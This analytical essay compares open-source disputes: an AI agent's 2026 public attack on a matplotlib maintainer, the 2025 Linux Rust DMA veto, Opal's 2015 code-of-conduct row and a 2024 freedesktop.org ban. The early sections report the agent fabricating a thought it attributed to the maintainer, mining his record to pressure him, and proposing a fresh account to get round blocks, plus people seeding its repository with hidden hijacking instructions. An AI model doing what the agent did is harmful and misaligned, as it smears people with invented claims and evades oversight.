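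The reactions in the pull request thread look far more lopsided. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), the comment in which the agent linked to its post had drawn 7 thumbs up, 245 thumbs down and 59 laughing faces by 13 February. Only about 3 per cent of the thumbs were up. The source is second-hand and not very careful. It gets Jody Klymak's first name wrong and gives the thread over 180 comments, where Edwards and Orland had counted 45.

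Even if the counts are roughly right, they don't contradict the quarter. People voting in the thread could see Shambaugh's and Hoffmann's explanations on the same page. They also needed a GitHub account, and many had probably come from Hacker News, where two discussions of the affair collected about 1,500 comments, according to Longterm Wiki. Someone who gave a thumbs down could have disliked the personal attack but agreed that matplotlib should judge code on its merits. So the votes show that the comment was very unpopular with the people who saw it in context, but they provide little evidence of what those people thought of the policy.

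### Ars Technica and justified pressure

On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published the report that it later had to take down. One of its invented quotations had Shambaugh predicting that the line between human intent and machine output would become harder to trace. Shambaugh had set his site to block AI scrapers, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible sentences. Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, later took responsibility. According to 404 Media, he said he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used a ChatGPT paraphrase instead of the real words.

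TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says that the site took two days to withdraw the article. 404 Media says the site withdrew it the same Friday, and a staff member's forum message, which a reader copied under Shambaugh's post, supports the earlier date. The two days probably refer to Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) of 15 February, in which editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations fabricated and the episode "a serious failure of our standards", and apologised to Shambaugh. The site later dismissed Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* first reported.

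Shambaugh saw this as an example of the system working. More than 1,300 people commented on Ars Technica's statement, and in his view they knew whom to be unhappy with, which principle was at stake and how to apply "justified reputational pressure". The site depends on its readers' trust, so it had a reason to put things right.

The readers' pressure was real leverage, since a thousand angry readers would be unpleasant even for an editor who had done nothing wrong. The pressure was fair because anyone could search Shambaugh's blog and fail to find the quotations, and Ars Technica had a written policy against publishing unlabeled AI-generated material. Readers were asking for something the site already owed them. The agent's accusation of insecurity could not be checked in a comparable way, and matplotlib had no obligation to merge anyone's code.

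The example is weaker evidence that the crowd brought about the correction. Those 1,300 comments appeared under the statement, when the article had been down for two days. Readers were discussing the story in the forum before then, but Shambaugh had also pointed out the false quotations, and a complaint from the person misquoted might have been enough. The editors may have acted quickly because they feared losing readers. It is also unclear what part, if any, the commenters played in Edwards losing his job, a far heavier penalty than a correction.

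Shambaugh argues more broadly that this kind of pressure depends on identity. He asks, "Without identity, who would we punish or know to ignore?" and calls the agent untraceable and unaccountable. He wants rules that would identify AI agents and make operators liable for them. The episode supports him only in part, because criticism reached the agent and its operator while nobody knew who ran it. The agent apologised within about a day. By the operator's account, the agent had passed on the criticism and the operator had told it to behave better.

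Its effect was limited, though. The operator let the agent continue and gave a conditional apology, quoted by The Decoder: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." An account can build a reputation under any name, and maintainers can block it, but its owner can open another and so has little to lose from a bad reputation. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent had suggested closing the pull request and reopening it from a different account.

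Shambaugh's claim therefore holds for punishing an author and deterring others, but not for finding out whether an accusation is true. Readers could check the agent's figures against GitHub, and nimble caught a mistake in them, without knowing who the operator was. The dispute was unfair because only Shambaugh had anything at stake. He had posted under his own name for years, and the agent searched that record for material.

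### Shambaugh's own post

Shambaugh also took the dispute to the public, and he drew a much bigger audience than the agent had. He wrote of "terror" and blackmail, and says openly that he wanted to establish "a strong counter-narrative". Some of that audience behaved badly. Commenters on his blog reported that visitors were filling the agent's repository with hidden instructions meant to hijack or disable AI models, and one commenter said the humans scared him most.

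His post differed from the agent's in what he had tried first and what he wanted. He had answered the agent at length in the thread, and he wrote the post only after it accused him in public. He first asked the agent's operator to get in touch, anonymously if they liked, and later asked them to shut the agent down. He had no refusal to overturn, since his side had already won the argument about the code.

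Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. That restraint is slightly at odds with his argument that operators should be traceable. A name would have let people hold the operator responsible, but it would also have given an angry crowd a target. He seems to want authorities and platforms, rather than the public, to have the name.

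Shambaugh and the agent also differed in how they used evidence. Shambaugh released the activity data for anyone to download and set out the case against his own preferred explanation. The agent made up a thought, attributed it to him and used it as proof. His posts do contain some overstatement, though. Each follow-up opens with a summary in which he says the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack, even the post in which he puts the chance that it acted autonomously at 75 per cent.

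## The Linux kernel, 2025: calling in the top maintainer, then social media

The agent at matplotlib published its attack before asking anyone in the project to review the refusal. A year earlier, a contributor to the Linux kernel took a dispute to its top maintainer, Linus Torvalds. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware and shares it among programs. Individual maintainers look after its parts, and Torvalds can overrule them. In January 2025 a developer, Danilo Krummrich, asked him whether one maintainer could block code written in the Rust language. Five days later Hector Martin, who led a project to run Linux on Apple's computers, took the dispute to social media and then called on Torvalds as well.

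### What the patches were for

A driver is the code through which the kernel operates a particular device, such as a network card. Most devices can move data in and out of the computer's memory without involving the processor, a method called direct memory access, or DMA. Corbet (2025) explained in *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping*, written for the Linux news site LWN, that devices rarely perform well without DMA and that a shared layer of kernel code hides the differences between kinds of computer. That layer is written in C, like most of the kernel. Torvalds had accepted some Rust code on a trial basis because Rust's compiler rejects many memory mistakes that C compilers accept.

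A Rust driver needs wrapper code to call the kernel's C functions. Abdiel Janulgue's patch series, the emailed equivalent of a pull request, added one small set of DMA wrappers for Rust drivers to share. If ten Rust drivers use DMA and someone changes one of the C functions, a Rust developer has to fix one shared file instead of a separate copy in each driver.

Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the DMA code, replied to the patches on the kernel's public mailing list on 8 January with a single line, "No rust code in kernel/dma, please" (Hellwig, 2025). The patches put nothing in that directory. When Miguel Ojeda of the Rust for Linux project asked what he suggested, Hellwig told him to keep the wrappers in his own code and stop making life painful for others. Krummrich answered that the wrappers were already separate and that the Rust developers would maintain them. After several days without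 a reply, Krummrich wrote that he took this as agreed.

On 28 January Hellwig added a "Nacked-by" line, the kernel's formal mark of an objection. He turned down the offer of another maintainer and called the change a "cancer" spreading to the core of the kernel, though he said he meant a codebase in several languages, not Rust itself. Torvalds can merge a patch that carries such a line, but according to a comment by Corbet, this happens rarely, usually after a lot of discussion, and takes somebody with a lot of authority.

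### Hellwig's reasons

Hellwig's first messages were too short to make his argument clear, but on 31 January he wrote that Linux had survived so long only because it had no internal boundaries. A developer who improves a C function can update all the code in the kernel that calls it. Once some of the callers are in Rust, a developer who doesn't know Rust can't finish the job alone. This is true whichever directory the Rust code is in and whoever maintains it, which is why Hellwig said Krummrich's offer didn't help him.

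On 18 February, Hellwig (2025) gave more reasons in the thread *Rust kernel policy*. He predicted that wrappers would spread into every part of the kernel with no clear rule about which language belonged where. He had worked on a two-language project before and remembered people constantly rewriting parts from one language into the other and back. He also argued that new drivers in Rust would not fix the memory mistakes already in the C code, where core maintainers were resisting much simpler safety checks. And if Rust made drivers easier to write, he said, the overworked people who maintained the code underneath would have more to do. He had written some Rust and recommended it for new projects.

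There was some evidence for his worry. In an exchange with Greg Kroah-Hartman, another of the kernel's most senior maintainers, Jason Gunthorpe pointed to a recent case in which Rust build problems had led Torvalds to delay a pull request and caused some C patches to be dropped (quoted in Greg KH (2025)). Kroah-Hartman replied that the cause was a tool fault that people had missed over the holidays. One incident proves little, but Rust had delayed C developers.

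Readers commenting on Corbet's article raised a subtler problem. If a C function is changed so that it behaves differently only in unusual conditions, a Rust driver that calls it may still compile and then fail. Whoever traces the fault will find the C change and complain to the C maintainer. Another reader answered that such changes are rare, because developers usually change a function in a way that stops outdated callers from compiling.

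These are serious arguments against having Rust in Linux at all, but Hellwig did not identify a fault in Janulgue's code. Torvalds had already accepted a second language, at least provisionally, and Hellwig was using his authority over one part of the kernel to resist that decision.

### Asking Torvalds to decide

On 29 January, Krummrich (2025) wrote that he accepted Hellwig's wish not to be involved, and explained again that without shared wrappers every driver would need its own copy. Krummrich, also a maintainer, thought a maintainer's role did not include restricting who could use a public kernel interface out of personal preference. He then addressed Kroah-Hartman and Torvalds by their first names and said he believed the question was for them.

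Krummrich's message was an internal appeal with almost no leverage, since it gave Torvalds no reason to decide either way except its argument. If Hellwig was right about what maintainers may refuse, Torvalds could say so, and Krummrich would have lost in front of the same readers.

Even so, tagging Torvalds in public had drawbacks. An LWN reader, dmv (2025), in *Time to step up, Linus/GregKH*, thought the Rust developers had good reason to ask but "cringed" at how they did it, and would have preferred a private message. If Torvalds intervened, the Rust developers might call on him whenever a maintainer pushed back, which would weaken a system that relies on maintainers to run their own areas. If he stayed out, people could read his silence as an answer because the request was public, and other maintainers would learn that someone who refused firmly enough could keep Rust away.

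That criticism is fair, but asking privately wouldn't have avoided the trouble. At some point Torvalds told Hellwig in private that he would merge Rust code over a maintainer's objection. Ojeda (2025) confirmed in *Rust kernel policy* that Torvalds had told him too. Other developers couldn't rely on a decision they had never seen, and Hellwig and Ojeda were soon arguing in public about whether the published policy matched it. A private message is probably kinder when a question affects only one patch. But Krummrich's question affected every maintainer whose code a Rust driver might call, so he had good reason to ask it where they could all read the answer.

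### Martin's post and his message to the list

Martin's project, Asahi Linux, was writing several drivers in Rust that would need DMA, so he had a stake in the result, though the patches weren't his. He later said he had found out about the dispute from LWN.

On 3 February Martin wrote about the dispute on Mastodon, a social network. He began by accusing a Linux maintainer of "openly admitting to attempting to sabotage" Rust for Linux, according to the text preserved by Rust Weekly, an account that shared the post. He considered Hellwig's behaviour grounds for removal under the code of conduct but doubted that much would happen. An edit at the end of the post links to his message to the mailing list, so he posted on Mastodon before he turned to Torvalds.

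This callout post was more accurate than the agent's about Shambaugh. Martin linked to Hellwig's emails, in which Hellwig had promised to do everything he could to stop a second language from spreading through the kernel. Martin was also right about the stakes. Corbet thought that no interesting drivers could be written in Rust without DMA. But "sabotage" suggests bad faith, and Hellwig had refused openly because he thought he was protecting the kernel. Martin also at first quoted the word "cancer" without Hellwig's explanation of what he meant. He addressed the explanation in a later edit, arguing that a codebase in two languages was the whole point of Rust for Linux. That was a reasonable reply, but people who had read the first version may never have seen it.

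Martin's message to the list opened with "Adding Linus". *On community influencing* (Martin, 2025) quoted it in full three days later. Martin wrote that unless Torvalds gave an authoritative answer, the Rust developers should ignore Hellwig and merge the patches once reviewers were satisfied. He argued that Hellwig's objection would no longer matter if Torvalds then took the code, and that Rust for Linux was as good as dead if Torvalds refused. He also told the Rust developers not to waste their energy on drama, which he blamed on "saboteur maintainers" who, he said, knew they would end up on the losing side of history.

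The practical part of this was good advice, since the outcome did depend on whether Torvalds took the code. As an appeal, it was worse than Krummrich's, which had asked what a maintainer may refuse. Martin asked much the same thing but also accused a colleague of Torvalds of sabotage, so Torvalds could hardly agree about the patches without seeming to agree with the accusation. Martin also posted in the wrong branch of the thread, interrupting a side discussion of the most practical of Hellwig's worries, what Torvalds would do when C changes broke Rust code. Gunthorpe (2025) asked him not to hijack that discussion, and Martin apologised.

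### "Tell me what does"

Simona Vetter and Dave Airlie, who worked on the kernel's graphics drivers, were the first to object. Neither opposed Rust. Vetter complained that Martin had a years-long habit of arriving late to quarrels and making them worse while other people were trying to calm them. She added that, with his following, he couldn't pass his posts off as jokes. Airlie thought Martin was on the right side of the argument, but said, "Being toxic on the right side of an argument is still toxic." He wanted no "brigading" or playing to the crowd, and said that the Rust and graphics teams were already handling the matter.

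Martin replied with a long list of complaints. He was tired of maintainers blocking good work without a technical reason, of valuable contributors giving up, and of people calling someone's work a cancer without consequences. He was also tired of reviewing patches in an email program and formatting code by hand. He finished, "If shaming on social media does not work, then tell me what does," and said he had run out of ideas.

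His defence of shaming was that the kernel offered no other remedy for the way maintainers behaved. He had some support for this. In November 2023 he had emailed Torvalds offering to talk about kernel maintenance, and in February 2025 he published the email as *Open invite to chat about kernel maintenance*, implying that Torvalds had never answered. (A commenter told him that the proper route would have been to propose a topic for the annual maintainers' summit.)

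Dr. Greg (2025), in *On community influencing*, is a better witness because he disagreed with these methods and did not want people berated on social media. He had worked on Linux since 1991 and had submitted four patch series over two years without anyone reviewing a line. When he waited two months and asked about one of them, he was told that further enquiries would probably get his work ignored. He suggested a code of standards for maintainers and pointed out that forking, the traditional protection in open source, doesn't work for something as large as Linux. Some other projects have written procedures for appeals, but the kernel evidently had nothing that he thought he could use.

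The grievance about bad review tools and years of slow progress was real, but it justified very little of what Martin did in this case. It was a poor reason to accuse one man of sabotage over one patch series. Martin wrote that he was tired of politely pointing out hostile behaviour and seeing nothing change, then added in brackets that this referred to "other instances, not this instance". In this instance, Krummrich had already put the question to the person who could settle it, and that appeal was five days old.

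Torvalds (2025) answered within hours in *On community influencing*. He told Martin to accept that "maybe the problem is you" and said that the kernel's process worked, despite its problems. He wrote that "social media brigading" made him want nothing to do with Martin's approach. He did not mention the patches. The dispute had shifted from a maintainer's veto to Martin's conduct, which Torvalds could rule on without discussing Rust. Schattschneider's warning about side conflicts applies, except that Martin had started this one himself and lost control of it.

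Martin later denied in a comment under LWN's *New leadership for Asahi Linux* (2025) that he had brigaded anyone, saying that ranting on social media isn't the same thing. The word didn't fit, because he did not ask readers in the post to contact Hellwig or write to the list. But a person with a large following can start a pile-on without asking for one, and the harm Vetter described did not depend on his intent. On 7 February Vetter reported hearing privately that his posts discouraged contributors more than she had assumed. Outsiders can't check this, but contributors who fear a crowd are unlikely to say so publicly.

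Krummrich answered Martin's question most directly, advising him to keep making good technical arguments, accept that some goals need groundwork first, and build bridges rather than burn them. Martin replied that technical arguments can't solve social problems. He conceded that they might get code into the kernel with enough patience, but said the process would remain demoralising and hostile to newcomers. Krummrich's method is a good way to get a patch merged, though Martin was right that a better patch does nothing about a rude reviewer. But Martin never explained how shaming Hellwig would make the next reviewer more polite, and Torvalds had just given him a reason to think it wouldn't.

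### Shaming on the mailing list

In *The elephant in the room*, LWN reader tchernobog (2025) thought that shaming on social media was obviously wrong but saw a double standard, because the kernel's mailing list is also public and shaming there has the same result for the target. Tchernobog thought Torvalds had dealt with only half of the problem.

Vetter's message of 7 February is the best evidence for this objection. She wrote that nobody changes people by telling them they are wrong, and in the same email told Martin to "Fuck off", repeating what she had already written about him on Mastodon. She also thought it "fairly plausible" that he needed the attention to bring in donations for Asahi Linux. Martin had said that he lived entirely on donations and that they had been falling since the project began. Vetter had no evidence of his motive, but she presented it as a guess, which the agent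 did not do with Shambaugh's supposed insecurity.

The list is fairer to the accused than Mastodon. On the list, the person under attack can answer in the same thread, and some readers have authority over the matter. On Mastodon, Hellwig would have had to defend himself to an audience that followed Martin. But tchernobog was right about the humiliation, and in one way the list is worse. Harsh words there often come from people who will decide whether to accept the target's next patch, a power that few of Martin's followers had. The list's audience isn't necessarily smaller either, since the technology press reports what Torvalds writes there.

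Hellwig's "cancer" is a weaker example because he was insulting a plan, whereas Martin called people saboteurs. Developers who had spent years on the plan probably took little comfort from that distinction. Torvalds never publicly criticised the word in these exchanges, but he did criticise Hellwig himself on the public list, nine days after tchernobog's comment.

### The ruling and what followed

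On 9 February Ojeda published a page describing the kernel's Rust policy as he understood it, which allowed parts of the kernel to go without Rust for the time being. Hellwig objected that the page contradicted what Torvalds had said in private. On 20 February Hellwig accused Ojeda of "a very dishonest way of communication", and Torvalds replied to Hellwig that evening.

Torvalds pointed out in *Rust kernel policy* that the patches did not touch the DMA code and only used it, as any driver does. He argued that a maintainer who could forbid that use because of the language could also forbid a driver for a device he disliked. Hellwig was in charge of his own code, but "not in charge of who uses the end result and how". Nobody had to write, read or care about Rust, but those who ignored it had no say in what the Rust developers did. The Rust developers would fix their own wrappers whenever the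 C code changed, and maintainers who wanted influence over the wrappers could get it by helping with them. Torvalds also allowed for arrangements between ignoring Rust and helping with it.

Torvalds had answered Krummrich's question almost exactly. Krummrich wrote the next day that he had added Torvalds to the original thread to get clarification on this point, and that much of the discussion since then had been about other things. He also thought that maintainers could still veto a misuse of their code that could hurt the kernel, but not on personal preference alone.

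Hellwig's practical worry was harder to answer. In *Rust kernel policy*, Pinchart (2025) listed three things developers had heard: no maintainer has to deal with Rust, no maintainer can block Rust wrappers, and nobody may release a kernel in which the Rust code fails to compile. He argued that they couldn't all be true. A C developer who doesn't know Rust might improve a DMA function and break its Rust wrapper. He would then have to deal with Rust, because his change couldn't be released until someone else repaired the wrapper.

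Torvalds replied that linux-next, a tree where developers combine pending changes, exists to catch such breakage before a release. That works as long as the Rust developers fix it quickly. Torvalds was asked whether he would take a C pull request that broke Rust, and said three days later that he had no black-and-white answer. He had settled who could refuse the wrappers, but not how long a C developer might have to wait for the Rust developers to fix them.

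Janulgue posted version 12 of the patches on 24 February. The main patch still carried Hellwig's Nacked-by line, so anyone merging it would see that they were overriding him. LWN's short report on the ruling, *Linus on Rust and the kernel's DMA layer* (2025), said the patches were highly likely to be merged for Linux 6.15. Linux 6.15 was released in May 2025 and included the wrappers. In December, the kernel's senior developers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment.

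Martin had left by the time of the ruling. On 6 February he gave up on being part of the kernel's maintainer community, and a week later Asahi Linux announced that he had resigned as its leader and that a committee of seven would replace him. When a pile-on ends with somebody leaving, it is usually the target, but here it was the person who had called for an audience. The exchange with Torvalds and Vetter clearly contributed to his first decision, but it is harder to say how much it had to do with the second. A reader quoted a passage from his farewell post about people who had stalked and harassed him and his family, and other readers couldn't tell whether that was connected to the kernel.

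### What the dates can show

Krummrich's appeal may have worked, and Martin's publicity may only have done harm. But Torvalds might have stayed silent if Martin hadn't made his silence embarrassing.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 January | Hellwig formally objects to the patches |
| 29 January | Krummrich asks Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman to decide |
| 30 January | LWN reports the dispute |
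| 3 February | Martin posts on Mastodon, then adds Torvalds to the thread |
| 6 February | Torvalds criticises Martin and doesn't mention the patches |
| By 9 February | Torvalds has told Hellwig and Ojeda privately that he will merge Rust over objections |
| 20 February | Torvalds rules in public |

The public ruling came 22 days after Krummrich's request and 17 days after Martin's post. That order fits both readings, since the ruling may have been due to either appeal or to neither.

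The private decision matters more, and nobody involved gave its date. Hellwig said Ojeda must have known about it when he posted the policy page on 9 February, and Ojeda agreed that he had. Martin's post might have influenced Torvalds if he made up his mind between 3 and 9 February, but can't have if he did so earlier. The emails that would settle this are private.

Hellwig's attack on Ojeda's page prompted the ruling of 20 February more directly than either appeal did. Torvalds was replying to the attack and quoted it at the top of his message. Martin may still have helped indirectly. Ojeda said he had published the page because of "the discussions in the last days", and the row about social media was a large part of those. But the veto was also a large part of them, and people would have gone on discussing it anyway.

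Another weakness in the idea that Torvalds had to be forced to decide is that he would have had to choose anyway when the patches reached him for merging, with or without outside attention. Four days before Martin posted, LWN's readers were already arguing about whether Torvalds should step in. At most, publicity could have led him to decide earlier, or to explain his decision in writing instead of merging the patches silently.

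It may even have delayed one. *The elephant in the room* (roc, 2025) started a discussion on 10 February by complaining that Torvalds still had to decide about the veto. Another reader suggested that he might prefer to merge the patches quietly, because if he approved them on the list, Martin's supporters could publicize the message as a victory. This is speculation, but it fits what Torvalds had told Martin about his approach.

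The first reading is closer to the evidence, though "only did harm" goes too far. Martin's departure and Vetter's report of frightened contributors are harms, and the public record contains no evidence of a benefit from Martin's post. However, some contributors may have been glad that somebody well known had publicly described what they were putting up with. Martin mentioned messages from people who avoided the kernel because of its hostility, and they are as hard to count as the people who told Vetter they were afraid of Martin.

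## Opal, 2015: arguing that a maintainer's views harm the project's name

The Opal dispute didn't involve a patch, unlike the matplotlib and Linux disputes, which both began with one that a maintainer didn't want. Opal is a compiler that turns Ruby programs into JavaScript, the language web browsers run. On 18 June 2015, Elia Schito, a core contributor, wrote about transgender people on Twitter. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a Ruby developer who maintained a model code of conduct called the Contributor Covenant, responded by opening issue 941 in Opal's GitHub repository.

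### Issue 941

Ehmke demanded Schito's removal only in her title, *Transphobic maintainer should be removed from project*. In her four-sentence text, she wrote that he was publicly calling trans people out for "not accepting reality" and that his Twitter profile named him as a core contributor to Opal. She then asked whether the other maintainers wanted this "to be reflected in the project" and whether any transgender developers would feel comfortable contributing.

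A maintainer with the username meh closed the issue. He told Ehmke that if she wanted Schito gone she should first contribute as much to Opal as he had, and added, "you won't because you can't." He argued that technology has no morals, that Opal would accept anyone's contributions, and that if Schito turned his views against a contributor, that would be a reason to tell him to stop. According to a later commenter, meh also said that the tweets didn't represent the project and that he was open to a code of conduct. That was a reasonable answer to Ehmke's first question, but he had already insulted her.

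People who came to judge Schito had little evidence. The issue contained three quoted words and a link to a tweet by somebody else in the argument. One commenter who searched Twitter found accusations without sources, tweets in Italian and signs that other tweets were missing. Another, who had taken part in the exchange, read Schito's tweet as making two separate points and thought people had overreacted to it.

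Anarchaserver's *OpalGate incident*, a copy of a wiki page that takes Ehmke's side, counts 374 comments on the issue from 67 participants. Some participants were sock puppets (false accounts), which arrived after the issue reached Hacker News, the message board 4chan and sites linked to Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. A second issue, 942, proposed a code of conduct and drew 436 comments from 60 participants.

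Adam Beynon, who owned the project, locked issue 941 and said he wanted to move the conversation somewhere more suitable. He called the discrimination on display "quite frankly, alarming", thanked those who had tried to improve the community, and wrote that the matter could have been settled peacefully. Opal adopted version 1.0 of Ehmke's Contributor Covenant. Sturgeon's *Codes of Conduct* reports that Beynon said elsewhere, apparently to Ehmke, that she had been right to speak out.

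Schito remained a maintainer. He was still merging code into Opal in July 2019, and gem.sh's *opal* page lists him first among the authors of version 1.0.2.

### The reputation appeal as an argument

Ehmke's questions contain an argument that people have used in many other projects:

- Outsiders attribute a core contributor's public conduct to the project.
- Conduct like Schito's, once they attribute it to the project, keeps people away.
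- A project may act against a member whose outside conduct keeps people away.
- Therefore Opal may act against Schito.

This conclusion is weaker than the issue's title. Opal could also have acted by publicly disowning the tweets or by asking Schito to take its name out of his profile. To justify removing him, Ehmke needed to show that no milder step would be enough and that Opal would gain more than it lost.

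Whether outsiders blame a project for its members is a question of fact. Schito's profile made it easy to connect him with Opal, and at least one group of developers, who had built Clearwater.rb on Opal, worried about this. They had wanted their first blog post to announce version 1.0, but published *We support transgender developers* instead. They reasoned that praise for their work was praise for Opal by proxy, and evidently feared that they could be blamed for Opal in turn. But the post accuses two of Opal's core contributors, although Ehmke had complained about only one, so the thread on issue 941 had probably added to the blame. Better evidence would come from people who read the tweets before the issue existed and thought less of Opal because of them. The maintainers needed some idea of how many such people there were besides Ehmke.

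The evidence that such conduct keeps people away is mixed. A commenter called strand, who described themselves as a queer contributor, refused to work on any project that Schito maintained. *Transphobia in open source*, a personal blog post, contains a similar refusal to work knowingly with anyone who has publicly expressed transphobic views. Both are clear statements that a person's public opinions can drive contributors away from a project. Others in the thread were reacting at least partly to meh. One developer who often worked on similar tools had been interested in Opal but decided against contributing because of how meh treated Ehmke. Their comments are good evidence that rudeness inside a project keeps people away, but much weaker evidence that tweets outside it do.

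Another commenter, sellout, argued that a maintainer's views affect which patches people submit as well as which ones the project accepts. This is probably true but very hard to test, because nobody can count patches that were never submitted. Someone could compare the number of new contributors before and after the tweets with the number at similar projects, but 810 comments of public argument arrived at almost the same time, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate. Sturgeon says that Opal "didn't suffer at all" but gives no figures, and he would have had the same trouble finding them.

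Discipline can drive people away too. A reader who commented on Coding Horror's *The Hugging Will Continue Until Morale Improves* had tried to keep out of such quarrels, but after reading the Opal thread found it hard to stay neutral and was exasperated with the complainers. In issue 941, a supporter of Ehmke's asked whether Opal really valued one contributor over hundreds of future ones. Nobody knew how many future contributors Opal would lose by keeping Schito, or how many people would leave if Schito went.

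### Whose absence counts

Counting contributors cannot show that a project is entitled to punish its members for what they say elsewhere. When the Opal case came up on the mailing list of PostgreSQL, a database project, Grittner (2016) declined to read the thread but opposed any code of conduct that tried to control contributors' speech outside the project's own lists and events, "regardless of how offensive" he might find that speech. Ehmke (2015), in *The New Normal*, quotes a more practical objection from Robert Melton, a contributor to the Go programming language. Melton feared that untrained engineers who knew the people involved would hear part of the facts and reach a verdict that could destroy someone's career. Ehmke was collecting arguments she rejected, but this one describes issue 941 rather well.

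The argument also applies whatever opinion the maintainer holds. In a project where most contributors disapprove of transgender people, a maintainer who publicly supported them might keep people away, and the project could use the same reasoning to remove her. Ehmke would surely reject that use of the argument, so she needs to explain why some people's reasons for staying away count for more than others'.

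One answer is that some of them have grounds to expect unfair treatment. A transgender developer who reads that a core contributor thinks people like her don't accept reality may doubt that he will review her patch fairly. Someone who only dislikes his opinions about tax has no such worry. This answer strengthens the argument but limits it to people with such grounds, and it makes Schito's record as a reviewer relevant. Ehmke's complaint gave no example of him mistreating a contributor.

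Meh's rule was to wait for such an example. That protects people from being punished for their opinions, but the first person mistreated has to prove it. Anarchaserver points out that she might also have to tell the project she is transgender to complain. A biased refusal would be hard to recognise, since a maintainer can always cite upkeep as the reason for rejecting a patch. She could reasonably decide to work on another project instead, without meh ever learning why.

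### When a forecast is also a threat

Ehmke's second question implied a prediction that transgender developers would not feel comfortable contributing. Like the warnings Elster describes, such a prediction can be a disguised threat if the speaker intends to cause the harm unless the maintainers give in.

Suppose that 20 possible contributors would have come across a maintainer's tweets by themselves, and five of them would have stayed away. A critic with 30,000 followers writes to the project, "You are going to lose contributors over this." If the critic means those five, this is a useful forecast. But the critic may be planning to publicise the tweets if the maintainers do nothing, which might put off another 200 people, and a warning about losing them is a threat. The maintainers can't tell from the sentence which group the critic means.

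One way to find out is to ask what the critic would predict if she promised to say nothing more. Her forecast about the five, if honest, would be just as strong, but she would no longer predict the loss of the other 200. Critics may have good reasons not to promise, though. If the tweets are a sign of how the maintainer treats people, newcomers might want to know before they send him their work.

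It seems unfair to call Ehmke's forecast a threat, although Schito was still accused in a public title. She attached no condition to the forecast and didn't say what she would do if Opal refused. She could not have planned meh's reply, which did much of the visible damage, and according to Sturgeon she was unhappy with how the affair turned out. But she made the forecast in public, so it began to come true at once, partly because of the issue itself. A commenter called aredridel, who had never heard of Opal before the issue, found the project "super relevant to my interests" but decided to stay away because of the people involved. When an AI agent accused Shambaugh of hurting matplotlib, there was much less harm to predict, apart from the effects of the agent's own post.

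In Elster's terms, strand's refusal to contribute counts as a threat if strand meant it to change the Opal maintainers' minds, but it was an acceptable one. Strand owed Opal no work, and the maintainers needed to hear from people like strand to judge whether Ehmke was right.

### The Contributor Covenant's scope clause

Sturgeon says that the Covenant gained a section on scope after the Opal dispute. Under that section, whether the code covers outside conduct depends on the capacity in which a person was acting. Penpot's *Code of Conduct*, adapted from version 1.1, covers public spaces "when an individual is representing the project or its community". Version 1.4, which ViewComponent's *Contributor Covenant Code of Conduct* adapts, lets maintainers define representation further. Version 2.1, as copied in Dubhawks' *Contributor Covenant Code of Conduct*, applies outside the community's own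 spaces only to someone "officially representing the community in public spaces", such as by using an official email address, posting from an official social media account or acting as an appointed representative at an event.

Schito was posting as himself, with Opal's name in his profile. Under version 1.1, a maintainer could argue that this counted as representing the project, and under 1.4 the maintainers could have settled it with a definition. The word "officially" in 2.1 and the examples after it make that reading difficult, so Ehmke's complaint would probably fail under a later version of her own code. But the clause only leaves out posts on personal accounts, and a project can write its own rule to cover them, so Sturgeon goes too far when he says that the Covenant explicitly gives people the freedom to post what they like there.

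A test based on capacity is fairly easy to apply, and maintainers don't have to judge each other's politics. But it ignores the harm Ehmke was worried about. A newcomer who doubts that a reviewer will treat her fairly won't be reassured to learn that he was using his personal account. Some projects instead accept the risk of covering too much. One *Code of Conduct* on docs.rs, which hosts documentation for Rust libraries, lets maintainers declare a person unwelcome because of violations outside the community. That rule could apply to a maintainer who harasses people on another site, but it could also lead to complaints about any quarrel a member has ever had online.

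Opal later moved towards Grittner's position. It replaced the Covenant with guidelines that apply only to "collaborative space", such as mailing lists, patches and commit comments, and that ask participants to tolerate opposing views. The wording comes almost exactly from the wider Ruby community's guideline. Opal had probably made the change by August 2016, when somebody last edited the file, to shorten its name. Ehmke's appeal had led Opal to adopt a code of conduct, but within about a year the project seems to have replaced it with one that wouldn't have covered the tweets.

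### Freedesktop.org and Hyprland, 2024

Sturgeon also argued that a private address for complaints would have prevented the public row. In Sturgeon's view, the maintainers could have locked Ehmke's issue at once and sent her to that address, and the result would have been "No drama. No problems." In 2024, a conduct team began in private, but the dispute still became public.

Freedesktop.org hosts software that many Linux desktops share, and its conduct team enforces its own *Contributor Covenant Code of Conduct*. Hyprland, a separate project, arranges windows on the screen. Its developer goes by Vaxry. Titus's *Freedesktop Bans Hyprland*, an account sympathetic to Vaxry, traces the trouble to 2022, when a moderator on Hyprland's chat server changed a transgender user's nickname so that the pronouns read "who/cares". Vaxry also made remarks about it. On 19 March 2024, according to Titus, a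 member of freedesktop.org's leadership demanded a response from him. The concern resembled Ehmke's, since the team thought that behaviour in Hyprland's community reflected on freedesktop.org when freedesktop.org accepted contributions from that community.

By 9 April freedesktop.org had banned Vaxry, and he had published the emails and written about them on his blog. DeVault (2024) writes in *FDO's conduct enforcement actions regarding Vaxry* that Vaxry took the case to "the court of public opinion" in response to the ban. Other readers of the emails thought the team had banned him because he published them. The order matters for judging the team. If the ban was for what happened on the chat server, it was discipline for conduct in somebody else's community. That would be hard to justify under the Covenant's usual scope clause, because Vaxry wasn't representing freedesktop.org there. A ban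 for how he dealt with the conduct team would concern his behaviour towards freedesktop.org itself.

Private approaches had failed before the team wrote to Vaxry. DeVault had contacted him privately in February 2023 about toxicity in the Hyprland community, then published a critical post in September and talked with him privately again in the following weeks. By DeVault's own account, he never got through to Vaxry. The private attempts still had some value because they gave Vaxry a chance to respond without an audience, but Sturgeon, in claiming "no problems", assumes that the accused person will cooperate.

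Freedesktop.org's code of conduct requires the team to keep a reporter's identity confidential, but that rule doesn't stop the accused from publishing what the team sends him. Vaxry had an understandable reason to publish the emails. The people writing to him could ban him, they were asking about an old incident on a server they didn't run, and nobody outside could see whether they were being fair. Readers of the emails could judge the exchange from the messages, whereas Ehmke's readers had only three words from Schito.

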